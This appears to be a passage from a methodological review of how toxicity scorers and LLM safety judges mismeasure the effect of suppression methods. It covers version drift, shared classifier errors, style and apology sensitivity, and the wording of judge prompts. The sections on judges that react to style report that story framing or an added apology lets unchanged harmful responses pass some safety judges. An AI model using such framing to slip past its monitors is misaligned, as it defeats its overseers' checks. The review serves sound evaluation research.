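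An archive of Perspective scores cannot supply a score for a text that nobody sent to Perspective before the closure. This seriously limits suppression research, because every new method produces new outputs. A team that develops a steering method in 2027 will be able to look up scores for its prompts, but not for the continuations its model generates. It could train a classifier to imitate the archived scores, but that classifier would make errors of its own, which might well be largest on outputs unlike the archived texts. New tests of Perspective's biases, such as comparing its scores for the same statement written in two dialects, will also become impossible.

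The archive also does not recover earlier versions of Perspective. A toxicity probability published in 2021 depends on how Perspective worked then, and the archived scores come from the summer of 2026. Even those scores may not all come from the same version. Perspective gives users no version identifier, so Hartmann and colleagues recorded the time of each request as the nearest substitute. If Jigsaw updated the model during that summer, datasets scored before and after the update would differ, and no one could detect the update from the timestamps alone.

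Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions, the annotation guidelines and its remaining data on the distribution of scores. Researchers could use the models to keep scoring new texts. Jigsaw doesn't mention any such release in its notice.

### Judges that change behind the same name

Replacing Perspective with another commercial service would recreate the problem. OpenAI's free moderation service, which sorts text into 13 categories of harmful content, is available as "omni-moderation-latest". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this name is an alias for whichever model OpenAI currently uses. Two papers can therefore name the same scorer but have used different models.

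*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly sent 3,121 long texts about social issues, in English and Chinese, to OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Over the summer of 2025, the system detected both announced and unannounced changes by the providers.

A fixed model name doesn't fully solve this either. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can keep the model and change its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. The paper calls these changes "version drift" and the replacement or removal of a model "product drift". After either kind of drift, a researcher who compares scores from two dates has an old result that no longer describes the current scorer, and nothing in the result shows that it is out of date.

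The best measurements of drift in LLM judges come from subjects other than toxicity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same company.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores, old → new |
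|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

All five shifts were too large to be plausibly due to chance. Random variation was small by comparison, since minimizing the randomness in the judges' word choice moved no judge's average by more than 9 points. If a school had graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, its students would have appeared to get much worse.

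The correlations hardly changed, because correlation depends on whether a judge ranks essays in the same order as people, not on how strict it is. A researcher who checked only correlation would have approved the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Another measure of agreement, which is affected by strictness, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while this second measure stayed the same, but his prediction failed in four of the five cases. The study is a preprint by one researcher, who used each model through a single cloud platform, so the platform may have caused some of the shifts.

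Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, removed that uncertainty for three pairs of open models by running fixed copies of the weights to score 300 machine-learning research proposals. Each update changed the scores differently. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, regardless of their quality. Gemma 4 had almost the same average as Gemma 3, but it scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote a specific justification for each, so someone reading only the justifications would not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

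A toxicity judge that changed as Gemma did would distort suppression results even if researchers scored every output with the new version. It would give lower scores to mild texts and higher scores to severe ones, so the same method would seem to reduce toxicity more than it did under the old judge. Subtracting a constant from the new scores would not restore the old ones. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion between old and new scores for Qwen and Gemma, and it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

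Most of the apparent drift was random. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. About 25 percentage points of that change also occurred when one version scored the same proposals twice, so only about 12 points came from the new version. A team that compared a single run of each version and attributed every difference to the update would have overstated the drift roughly threefold.

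Newer judges are not consistently harsher or milder. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by about 0.7 standard deviations on the larger set of proposals, whereas Qwen became more generous. Copied baselines reliably favoured the newer method with Perspective, but with an LLM judge they may favour either method, and a reader can't tell which without rescoring. The sizes of these shifts don't carry over to toxicity either. Mistral's scores collapsed on research proposals but not on computer code, so a judge's behaviour on one kind of text is weak evidence about its behaviour on another.

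When the model under test is also a commercial service, a score may change because either the model or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell these apart. It simulates drift in the judge in two ways, by rescoring answers with a smaller model and by instructing the original judge to penalise every error. Suppression researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by saving the texts their models wrote, because if the same texts later receive different scores, the model that wrote them can't be the cause.

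Saved texts help less once the judge is gone. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off his access after the model had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. All 12 of his test requests failed, and he lost the English half of the comparison between Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Zhang and Yang's open judges are safer in this respect, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the same version again. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, they could record only OpenAI's dated model names, which don't guarantee that the weights stayed the same and will be useless once OpenAI withdraws the models.

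## When the suppression method changes the scorer's errors

A scorer's sensitivity and specificity depend on the texts it grades, and a suppression method changes those texts. The scorer's error rates can therefore change even if the scorer is frozen to prevent version drift. A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if the scorer has the same error rates on both models' outputs.

Suppose the scorer from the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, is used on a model whose true rate of toxic text is 20%. A suppression method teaches the model to insult people in politer words. The model writes as many toxic texts as before, but the scorer now catches only half of them. By the formula given earlier, the observed rate falls from 18.4% to 12.4%. A paper would report that the method removed about a third of the toxicity, although the true rate is still 20%.

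Suppression can also change the false alarm rate. If the model stops using harmless words that the scorer overrates, specificity rises and the observed rate falls, as it did after the scorer update in the earlier example. The table shows the observed rate after each change, with the true rate held constant.

| Change in the scorer's errors | True rate 20% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.4% | 3.8% |
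| sensitivity falls to 0.50 | 12.4% | 3.5% |
| specificity rises to 0.99 | 16.8% | 1.8% |

A loss of sensitivity distorts the result more when toxicity is common, but when toxicity is rare, a small drop in false alarms can make an ineffective method appear to halve it.

Very large reductions are harder to attribute to scorer error alone. For politer wording to account for all of a measured fall from 18.4% to 3.8%, the scorer's sensitivity would have to drop from 0.80 to about 0.07. A much smaller drop in sensitivity could produce a one-third difference between two methods.

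### One classifier as filter and grader

The clearest case of unequal errors is when one classifier both suppresses the trait and grades the result. For example, an output filter might make the model try again until the scorer doesn't flag its text. If 2,000 of 10,000 drafts are toxic, and the scorer flags 1,600 of those and 240 of the harmless ones, the filter lets through 400 toxic and 7,760 harmless texts. This cuts the true rate from 20% to 4.9%, but the same scorer would report 0%, because the only toxic texts left are ones it misses. A second scorer with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would report 6.8%. The more its mistakes overlapped with the first scorer's, the closer its figure would be to zero.

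Filtering the training data links the model's output to the scorer's errors less directly, because the model writes new text instead of repeating the documents it learned from. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to remove training documents and to grade the resulting models. They considered filtering with another classifier but chose Perspective because it most closely matched the target of their automatic evaluation. That choice makes sense for lowering the score, but toxic text that Perspective underrates stays in the training data. If the model learns to write similar text, Perspective will probably underrate that too. Hartmann and colleagues add that grading with the same tool can't reveal what the filter wrongly removed.

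DExperts, a suppression method that works while the model is writing, shows why the details of such a connection matter. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert). At each step, the main model gives every possible next token a raw score z, and the two copies give it scores z⁺ and z⁻. The method replaces z with

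z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where α sets the strength of the suppression. Liu and colleagues used α = 2, which multiplies a token's weight by the square of the ratio between the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities. A word that the anti-expert considers three times as likely as the expert does keeps only a ninth of its weight.

Liu and colleagues say they trained DExperts on comments that people had labelled for Jigsaw's competition on bias, although Hartmann and colleagues cite it as a method trained on labels that Perspective generated. Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that none had. They then used Perspective to score the output. DExperts and Perspective therefore share Jigsaw's approach to labelling. Because DExperts was trained on the annotators' labels, it could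 inherit their mistakes, such as marking harmless African American English as toxic, but not mistakes peculiar to Perspective.

One baseline in the same study depended more directly on Perspective, because it was GPT-2 trained further on the 2% of web documents that Perspective had scored as least toxic. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability was 0.520 for unmodified GPT-2, 0.360 for this baseline and 0.128 for DExperts. Perspective also graded the outputs, so training on text it had selected should have helped the baseline and can't explain why DExperts did better.

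Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of continuations. The workers judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, although its toxicity probability was 75% lower. The two figures measure different things. If every continuation is equally likely to be flagged, the toxicity probabilities correspond to about 3% of GPT-2's texts and 0.5% of DExperts' texts, so most pairs would have contained no toxic text. Welbl and colleagues point out that comparisons of this kind can give weight to small differences between texts that were already harmless. The crowdworkers' judgments support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size.

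### How independent a second classifier is

Welbl and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, so they built their output filter without it. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as a separate classifier on Jigsaw's set of nearly two million comments. By Perspective's scores, this filter alone cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05. The strictest training-data filter, which did use Perspective, reached only 0.17. A method can therefore get a very low score from Perspective without using it.

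The BERT filter and Perspective are still related because Jigsaw was responsible for the labels used to train both. According to Gehman and colleagues, Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The BERT filter was trained on a different collection. The small classifier that guides PPLM in the study by Welbl and colleagues was trained on one of Jigsaw's competition datasets. If annotators systematically misread a kind of text, all three classifiers may make the same mistake.

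Two studies show that some classifiers match Perspective much more closely than others. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that Perspective's scores for tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with those of Detoxify, which was also trained on Jigsaw's data, and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of toxic chatbots, found that Perspective agreed with the classifier ToxicBert in 96.1% of cases and with another, DSC, in 78.9%. The study also reports some of its results as graded by DSC, a more demanding check than ToxicBert, which would nearly always have given the same verdict as Perspective.

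High agreement doesn't prove that two classifiers share mistakes, because they also agree whenever both are right. A direct test would count how often both misjudge the same human-labelled text. Welbl and colleagues come close to this test by reporting how well each classifier's scores correlated with human ratings after different interventions.

| Model | BERT filter's correlation with people | Perspective's correlation with people |
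|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| training data filtered with Perspective | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| output filtered with BERT | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| both filters | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.54 | 0.59 |

If filtering with a classifier makes that classifier's scores less informative, Perspective's correlation with human ratings should fall most after the Perspective filter, and BERT's after the BERT filter. The second row fits this prediction, but the third contradicts it, because after the BERT filter BERT's scores tracked human ratings as well as before, while Perspective's tracked them much less well. Each row is based on about 300 texts, so a correlation could be off by roughly 0.1 in either direction. The texts were also chosen partly by their Perspective scores, which may have affected the two classifiers differently.

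These figures don't show how much using the same classifier for filtering and scoring distorts the results. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective stopped working as a measure once it was also used for filtering, which is too strong for this case. Human ratings confirmed that the filters, including the one based on Perspective, had reduced toxicity. But using the same classifier for both can exaggerate a reduction or hide its side effects.

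### What the model loses

A toxicity score covers only the texts a model writes, so it doesn't show which harmless texts the model has become worse at writing or continuing. Researchers can test for this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had 20 equally likely options.

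Xu and colleagues applied several suppression methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Each factor compares the model with its performance on the same tweets before suppression, so it doesn't matter if one set was harder to predict from the start. The researchers had used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from both sets, which probably made the second factor too low. Perspective may also have removed harmless tweets about minorities, and a method trained on similar labels would be most likely to suppress those tweets.

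For African American English (AAE), the researchers used tweets paired with White-aligned English versions that had the same meaning. Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions. The ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased the strength of GeDi, which adjusts GPT-2's word choices using the probabilities from a second, smaller model. Perplexity grows without limit as the probability a model gives the actual next word approaches zero, so the ratio mainly shows that strong suppression nearly ruled out some of the dialect's wording, not that the model became 400 times less useful to the dialect's speakers.

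Crowdworkers found a similar but milder problem when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from GPT-2. Xu and colleagues used the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets as prompts. All the methods produced less toxic text, but their continuations were consistently worse after AAE prompts, especially at staying on topic, which a toxicity score does not measure. The workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts.

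Welbl and colleagues found comparable drawbacks to filtering training data. They report loss per token, the natural logarithm of perplexity. With the strictest filter, loss on web documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 rose by 0.17, which raises perplexity by about 19%. On documents scored 0.5 or higher, loss rose by 0.9, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. The second increase is partly intended, since a detoxified model should be bad at predicting insults, but those documents also include harmless text that Perspective scored too high.

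The costs also differed between groups:

- The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about women.
- The unfiltered model did better on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on sentences about European Americans (3.68). Filtering caused the largest increase in loss for the Hispanic American sentences.
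- The model already had a higher loss on AAE tweets than on WAE tweets (5.53 and 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

Filtering therefore enlarged the model's existing weaknesses and created a gap between women and men where there had been almost none.

Welbl and colleagues found that annotators who read ordinary samples from the unfiltered and detoxified models differed by at most 4% in how often they considered the text grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt. Yet the strictest filter reduced the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests understanding of long passages, from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% scored by an unfiltered model less than a third of the size. Adding a few fluency ratings to a toxicity score may therefore not reveal a large loss of ability caused by suppression.

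Loss can miss serious damage too. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token by more than

−ln(ε) / n,

where n is the length of the text in tokens. The reason is that such a filter can make a text at most 1/ε times rarer, and the calculation spreads this change over all the tokens. With ε = 0.1, a filter could make harmless texts about women ten times rarer. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss would still rise by at most 0.023, or about 2% in perplexity. A large loss gap is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't show that a method treats groups equally.

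These side effects can lower the toxicity score, because a biased scorer makes fewer false flags when the model avoids harmless mentions of gay people. The studies by Xu, Welbl and their colleagues don't measure how much this contributed to the reductions they report. The size of the loss gaps suggests that researchers should check for it, particularly when the measured toxicity rate has already fallen to a few percent.

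### Judges that react to style

A suppression method that uses no classifier can also change the scorer's errors by changing how the model writes. Fine-tuning may make a model more formal, more apologetic or more likely to tell stories. These changes may alter the score even if people consider the content just as harmful.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this with four open safety judges. They took 100 model responses to harmful requests, half of which people had labelled unsafe, and had another language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. People then labelled the rewritten versions, and their labels matched the originals for all of the bullet-point and story versions and 99% of the news versions.

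The stories affected the judges most. The last column of the table below applies the judges' error rates to a hypothetical model that gives unsafe responses 20% of the time. All the figures show the change for the stories relative to the original responses.

| Judge | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Observed rate at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 35.2% → 24.0% |
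| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 18.0% → 9.2% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 29.2% → 22.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 28.8% → 34.0% |

A method that only made the model tell stories would appear to remove about a third of the unsafe responses when scored by the HarmBench judge and half when scored by ShieldGemma, but it would seem to make the model less safe when scored by Llama Guard. A researcher therefore can't correct for style by assuming that it always makes a method look better.

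The test used only 50 safe and 50 unsafe responses. The HarmBench judge missed 6 unsafe responses in their original form and 18 as stories, which is a clear difference, but Llama Guard's false alarms rose only from 6 to 9, which could be chance. A response could also become milder and still count as unsafe, so matching labels don't prove that the content was equally harmful. All four judges became slightly more accurate, though, when the responses were bullet points.

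An apology at the start of a response can also sway a judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Each judge compared a response with a copy that began with a sentence apologising and declining to answer. The copy was otherwise unchanged, so it still contained any misleading claim or dangerous instruction in the original. The judge could call either version safer or declare a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference of about 97%. Command R preferred the version without the apology by a net 49%, and Command R Plus nearly always declared a tie.

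The 97% overstates the problem for real comparisons. When two texts are otherwise identical, a judge may use an apology as a tiebreaker, and an answer that begins by declining is arguably slightly safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore ran a second test with responses from two models. They added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured how much more often the judge preferred that model. The largest shift was 15 percentage points, and nine of the 11 judges shifted by more than two points. Command R again shifted in the opposite direction, by eight points.

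A shift of 15 points is still large enough to reverse a comparison between two similar methods. In the second test, rewording responses at greater length had almost no effect, and adding a fake source made some judges rate a model as less safe, by up to eight points. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and they compared pairs of texts, whereas most suppression studies have a judge grade one text at a time. The effect may therefore differ considerably in size in a current study.

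Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority vote of three judges, chosen for their accuracy, their robustness or their opposite biases. This reduced the effect of apologies but didn't remove it. They had picked the judges using results from the same tests, so the panel might do worse on new texts.

The March 2026 audit *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the accuracy of safety judges varied with the model that wrote the text and with the text's subject, and was often close to chance. However, people had labelled only texts that one judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy cases.

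Checking a judge against human labels before a study doesn't necessarily reveal how sensitive the judge is to style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a test set in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology. A judge could closely match the human labels on that set by detecting apologies, and the agreement figure would not show whether it had also detected harmful content. In their tests, the judges that agreed most with human labels were not consistently the most resistant to such cues. If a suppression method makes a model apologise before giving the same harmful answer, the judge's earlier agreement with human labels doesn't show how accurate it is on the new output. Researchers need human labels for responses from the suppressed model as well as the original one.

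## How the verdict depends on the judge model and its instructions

The same language model can judge strictly under one set of instructions and leniently under another. An LLM judge's error rates therefore apply only to a specific combination of model, version, exact instructions and settings. Two papers that both name Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their judge may have used scorers that differ as much as two separate classifiers.

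### From a definition to a number

LLM judges also grade traits other than toxicity, as in the work on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. The vector for a trait such as sycophancy is the average of a model's internal activations over responses that show the trait, minus the average over responses that don't. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as their judge and checked it against human ratings.

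*Steering at the Source* (2026) follows their method and gives the judge a definition of the trait, the question and the model's answer. The judge must reply with a number from 0 to 100 or with the word "REFUSAL". How the researcher counts refusals can change the result considerably. Suppose suppression makes a model refuse 40 of 100 questions, and its other 60 answers score 50 on average. The trait score is 50 if the researcher drops the refusals and 30 if they count as zero.

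A rubric defines what the judge's scores mean. For compassion, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) divides the scale into five bands, from dismissive or cold (0–20) to exceptional empathy (81–100). If the prompt defines only the two ends of the scale, the meaning of an intermediate score such as 60 depends on the judge model.

A program then has to extract the score or verdict from the judge's reply, which sometimes fails. In one experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% of the replies contained no usable verdict. Excluding these replies has little effect on the measured rate if they are a random selection. But if a suppressed model shows a trait in 1% of the responses that received a usable verdict, counting the failures as positive would raise the measured rate to about 5.6%.

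Researchers often turn the judge's score into a category. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, counts a conversation as a failure if the judge scores it 2 or higher. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats scores below 30 and scores of 70 or more as clear expressions of opposite traits and discards everything between them.

Human checks often concentrate on the clear cases too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Two people compared pairs of texts, one scored below 20 by the judge and the other above 70, and agreed with its judgements 91% of the time. Agreement was 90% and 93% for sycophancy and slightly higher for evil. This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish strong expressions of a trait from weak ones, but many suppression methods lower a score from, say, 60 to 45, and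 the check included no pairs that close.

### Measuring agreement

Two judges can agree often by chance, particularly if both call nearly every text harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of texts on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags a text, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

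Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether models had complied with harmful requests, then had GPT-4o judge 250 of the same responses. One judge flagged 21 and the other 19, and they agreed on 95.2% of the responses. Two judges with those flag rates would agree on 85.3% by chance, so kappa is 0.67.

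The judges flagged 21 and 19 responses. Their 95.2% agreement means that they disagreed on 12 responses, so they flagged 14 in common. Those 12 disagreements are nearly half of the 26 responses that at least one judge flagged. Judges can therefore report the same rate for a model while disagreeing about which of its responses were harmful.

Kappa also depends on how common the trait is. The table compares the verdicts of the scorer from the running example (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.97) with the human reference.

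| True rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.5% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 93.6% | 0.79 |
| 5% | 96.2% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 96.8% | 0.32 |

As the true rate drops from 20% to 1%, raw agreement rises but kappa falls from 0.79 to 0.32, although the scorer hasn't changed. A kappa from a sample with many harmful texts is therefore a poor guide to agreement on a well-suppressed model's output. This limitation applies to the high kappa of 0.86 in the human check by Zhou and colleagues, because they deliberately included extra unsafe responses in their sample of 185. A single annotator labelled the sample. The kappa was 0.92 for English responses and just over 0.80 for Chinese and mixed-language ones.

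The judge in *FIGS* agreed with human labels at a weighted kappa of 0.75 on the validation set and 0.63 on a separate test set. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. People agreed with each other at 0.60, so even the lower figure is respectable. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-technology papers which found that fewer than 8% of studies using an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

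Researchers compare rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two rankings of six models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, they disagree on one of the 15 pairs, and tau is 0.87 instead of 1.

### Twelve wordings of one rubric

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the wording of the judge's instructions matters when the judge model and the definition of harm stay the same. He collected six models' answers to the 400 text requests for harmful material in HarmBench, a public benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under 12 different prompts, with its randomness setting at zero. Of the 28,812 judgements, 27,485 contained a usable verdict.

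All 12 prompts defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that would enable the requested behaviour. Six told the judge to split the response into claims and call the response harmful if any claim met the definition, while the other six asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge the persona of an experienced safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, which were meant to be equivalent.

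The table shows the share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful.

| Instructions | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall verdict, expert persona | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall verdict, no persona | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The answers were the same in every cell, yet the harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. In the first row, rewording the prompt alone moved it from 15.3% to 33.3%. If a researcher judged an unmodified model with version 3 and a supposedly safer one with version 1, a method that did nothing would appear to halve the harmful rate. Few researchers would change the prompt within a study, but those who copy baselines from another paper can easily make this comparison without noticing.

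Even a small difference in the prompt's wording can change the harmful rate. The bottom row compares a prompt to "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric" (version 1) with a prompt to "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" (version 2). DeepSeek's harmful rate was 31.8% with one prompt and 20.3% with the other.

Averaged over the six models, the largest gap between versions of the same instructions was 10.8 percentage points. Asking for an overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim analysis raised the average harmful rate by only about three points, and leaving out the persona raised it by less than two. The prompt's exact text is therefore more important to report than its type.

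The reason the versions differ is less clear. Version 3 produced the highest average rate in all four combinations. Zhang suggests that small differences in the expert persona, such as "seasoned content safety specialist" in version 3, may have made the judge stricter. But the persona can't explain why version 3 was also the strictest in the rows without one. Each prompt also included a user message presenting the request and the response. Zhang describes these messages as having the same structure but reproduces only the system prompts, so some of the effect may come from wording that readers can't see.

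The ranking of the models varied less across prompts than their rates of harmful answers did. DeepSeek was the least safe model under every prompt, and the mean tau between the rankings was 0.89, equivalent to slightly less than one reversed pair out of 15. Models with similar rates did sometimes change order. Under version 1 of the claim-by-claim prompt with a persona, the judge called 7.9% of GLM-5's answers harmful and 5.8% of Sonnet 4.6's. Under version 1 of the overall prompt with a persona, it called 15.0% of GLM-5's answers harmful and 16.8% of Sonnet's. These gaps are only seven or eight answers out of 400, and Sonnet had the higher rate under just two of the 12 prompts.

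Comparing rates from different judge prompts can cause much larger errors. DeepSeek's harmful rate was higher than GLM-5's under each of the 12 prompts. But GLM-5's rate under one prompt was 26.6%, twice DeepSeek's lowest rate of 13.3% under another, so comparing those two published figures would reverse the ranking.

### What the disagreement was about

Most of the variation in Zhang's results comes from copyright requests. HarmBench includes 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted material, and the share of responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points between judge prompts. The next most sensitive category, misinformation, varied by only 5.4 points.

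Averaged over the six models, the total harmful rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a difference of 11.9 points. If the category figures also combine the six models, as they appear to, the six categories other than copyright could together explain at most 2.7 of those points. More than three-quarters of the difference must then come from disagreements about copyright, such as whether a paraphrased passage of a book counts as harmful. The shared definition emphasizes actionable information, so it offers little help with that question.

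This makes the study less worrying for toxicity research, but the remaining variation still matters. Without the copyright requests, the average harmful rate would be about 7% and could still vary by up to 3.5 points. A change of that size could account for the entire effect of a suppression method reported to reduce a rate from 8% to 5%.

Harassment is the category closest to toxicity, and the judge found no harmful answers to its 25 requests from any model under any prompt. This doesn't show that verdicts on harassment are robust, because a rate of zero can't fall and clearly harmless answers would get the same verdict under each prompt. HarmBench also differs from a toxicity study in that it measures whether a model helped with a harmful request, not whether the text itself is abusive.

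Zhang acknowledges that, without human labels, his results show how much the prompts disagree but not which one is most accurate. The strictest prompt may have caught real harm that the others missed, or may have produced more false alarms. Each model also answered each request only once, and all the main results come from a single judge model.

### Changing the judge as well as the wording

In a second analysis, Zhang divided the same 12 prompts among three judge models. Mean kappa between configurations fell from 0.62 to 0.47, and mean tau between their rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.74, which corresponds to about two reversed pairs out of 15. Since both analyses used the same prompts, the extra disagreement is evidence that the judge model matters too.

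The design is much less informative about how the judges differ, because each received a different set of prompts. Zhang reports that GLM-5 gave systematically higher harmful rates than the other two judges. But GLM-5 received all four version 3 prompts, which had also made Sonnet strict. Averaging Sonnet's published rates over the same prompts allows a fairer comparison.

| Prompts | Judge in the second analysis | That judge's average rate | Sonnet's average rate on the same prompts |
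|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, versions 1 and 2 | Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Overall verdict, versions 1 and 2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| All prompts, version 3 | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

When the judges were given matching prompts, Sonnet was stricter than the other two. GLM-5 looked like the harshest judge only because it had the harshest instructions. Whenever two papers differ in both judge model and prompt, readers could similarly mistake an effect of the prompt for a difference between the models.

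The study by Zhou and colleagues is more reassuring about Sonnet 4.6. Two models each answered the same 370 requests five times. DeepSeek V3 nearly always worded its answers differently, but Sonnet's verdict on whether they were unsafe never changed for either model. Together with the human kappa of 0.86, this suggests that Sonnet's verdicts were consistent and mostly accurate.

The two studies are compatible. A judge's verdict can be robust to small changes in the response but not to changes in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested the first and kept the judge's instructions fixed, while Zhang tested the second. Zhou and colleagues also used requests about physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence, but none about copyright.

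### Which traits judges agree on

Judges agree most about traits with explicit evidence in the text. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judge models the same responses from GPT-4o-mini. Of the English responses, 56 answered requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. Another 300 concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as hiring. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The table shows agreement on three of these questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

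| Question | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Alpha | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 95% | 0.90 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Is the response safe? | 92% | 0.60 | 74% | −0.04 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 54% | 0.03 | 85% | 0.19 |

Refusals are usually obvious from their wording, so the judges agreed closely on them in the first group. In the second group, GPT-4o-mini hardly ever refused. The judges agreed on 99.8% of the responses, but alpha was only 0.40 because they would have agreed on almost all of them by chance. A strongly suppressed trait also produces high raw agreement with a low alpha.

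The six judges agreed no better than chance on whether the advice was safe. The disagreement came mainly from different definitions of safety, not random error. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges generally accepted it. Clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement, though Alloula and colleagues found that judges often ignore a supplied definition that conflicts with their training.

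The judges were also sensitive to phrasing. When GPT-4o-mini reworded the advice without changing its content, Haiku's safety verdicts on versions of the same response matched about 85% of the time. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting missing content. It sometimes rated a response safe in English and unsafe in Hindi, even though both versions lacked the same warning.

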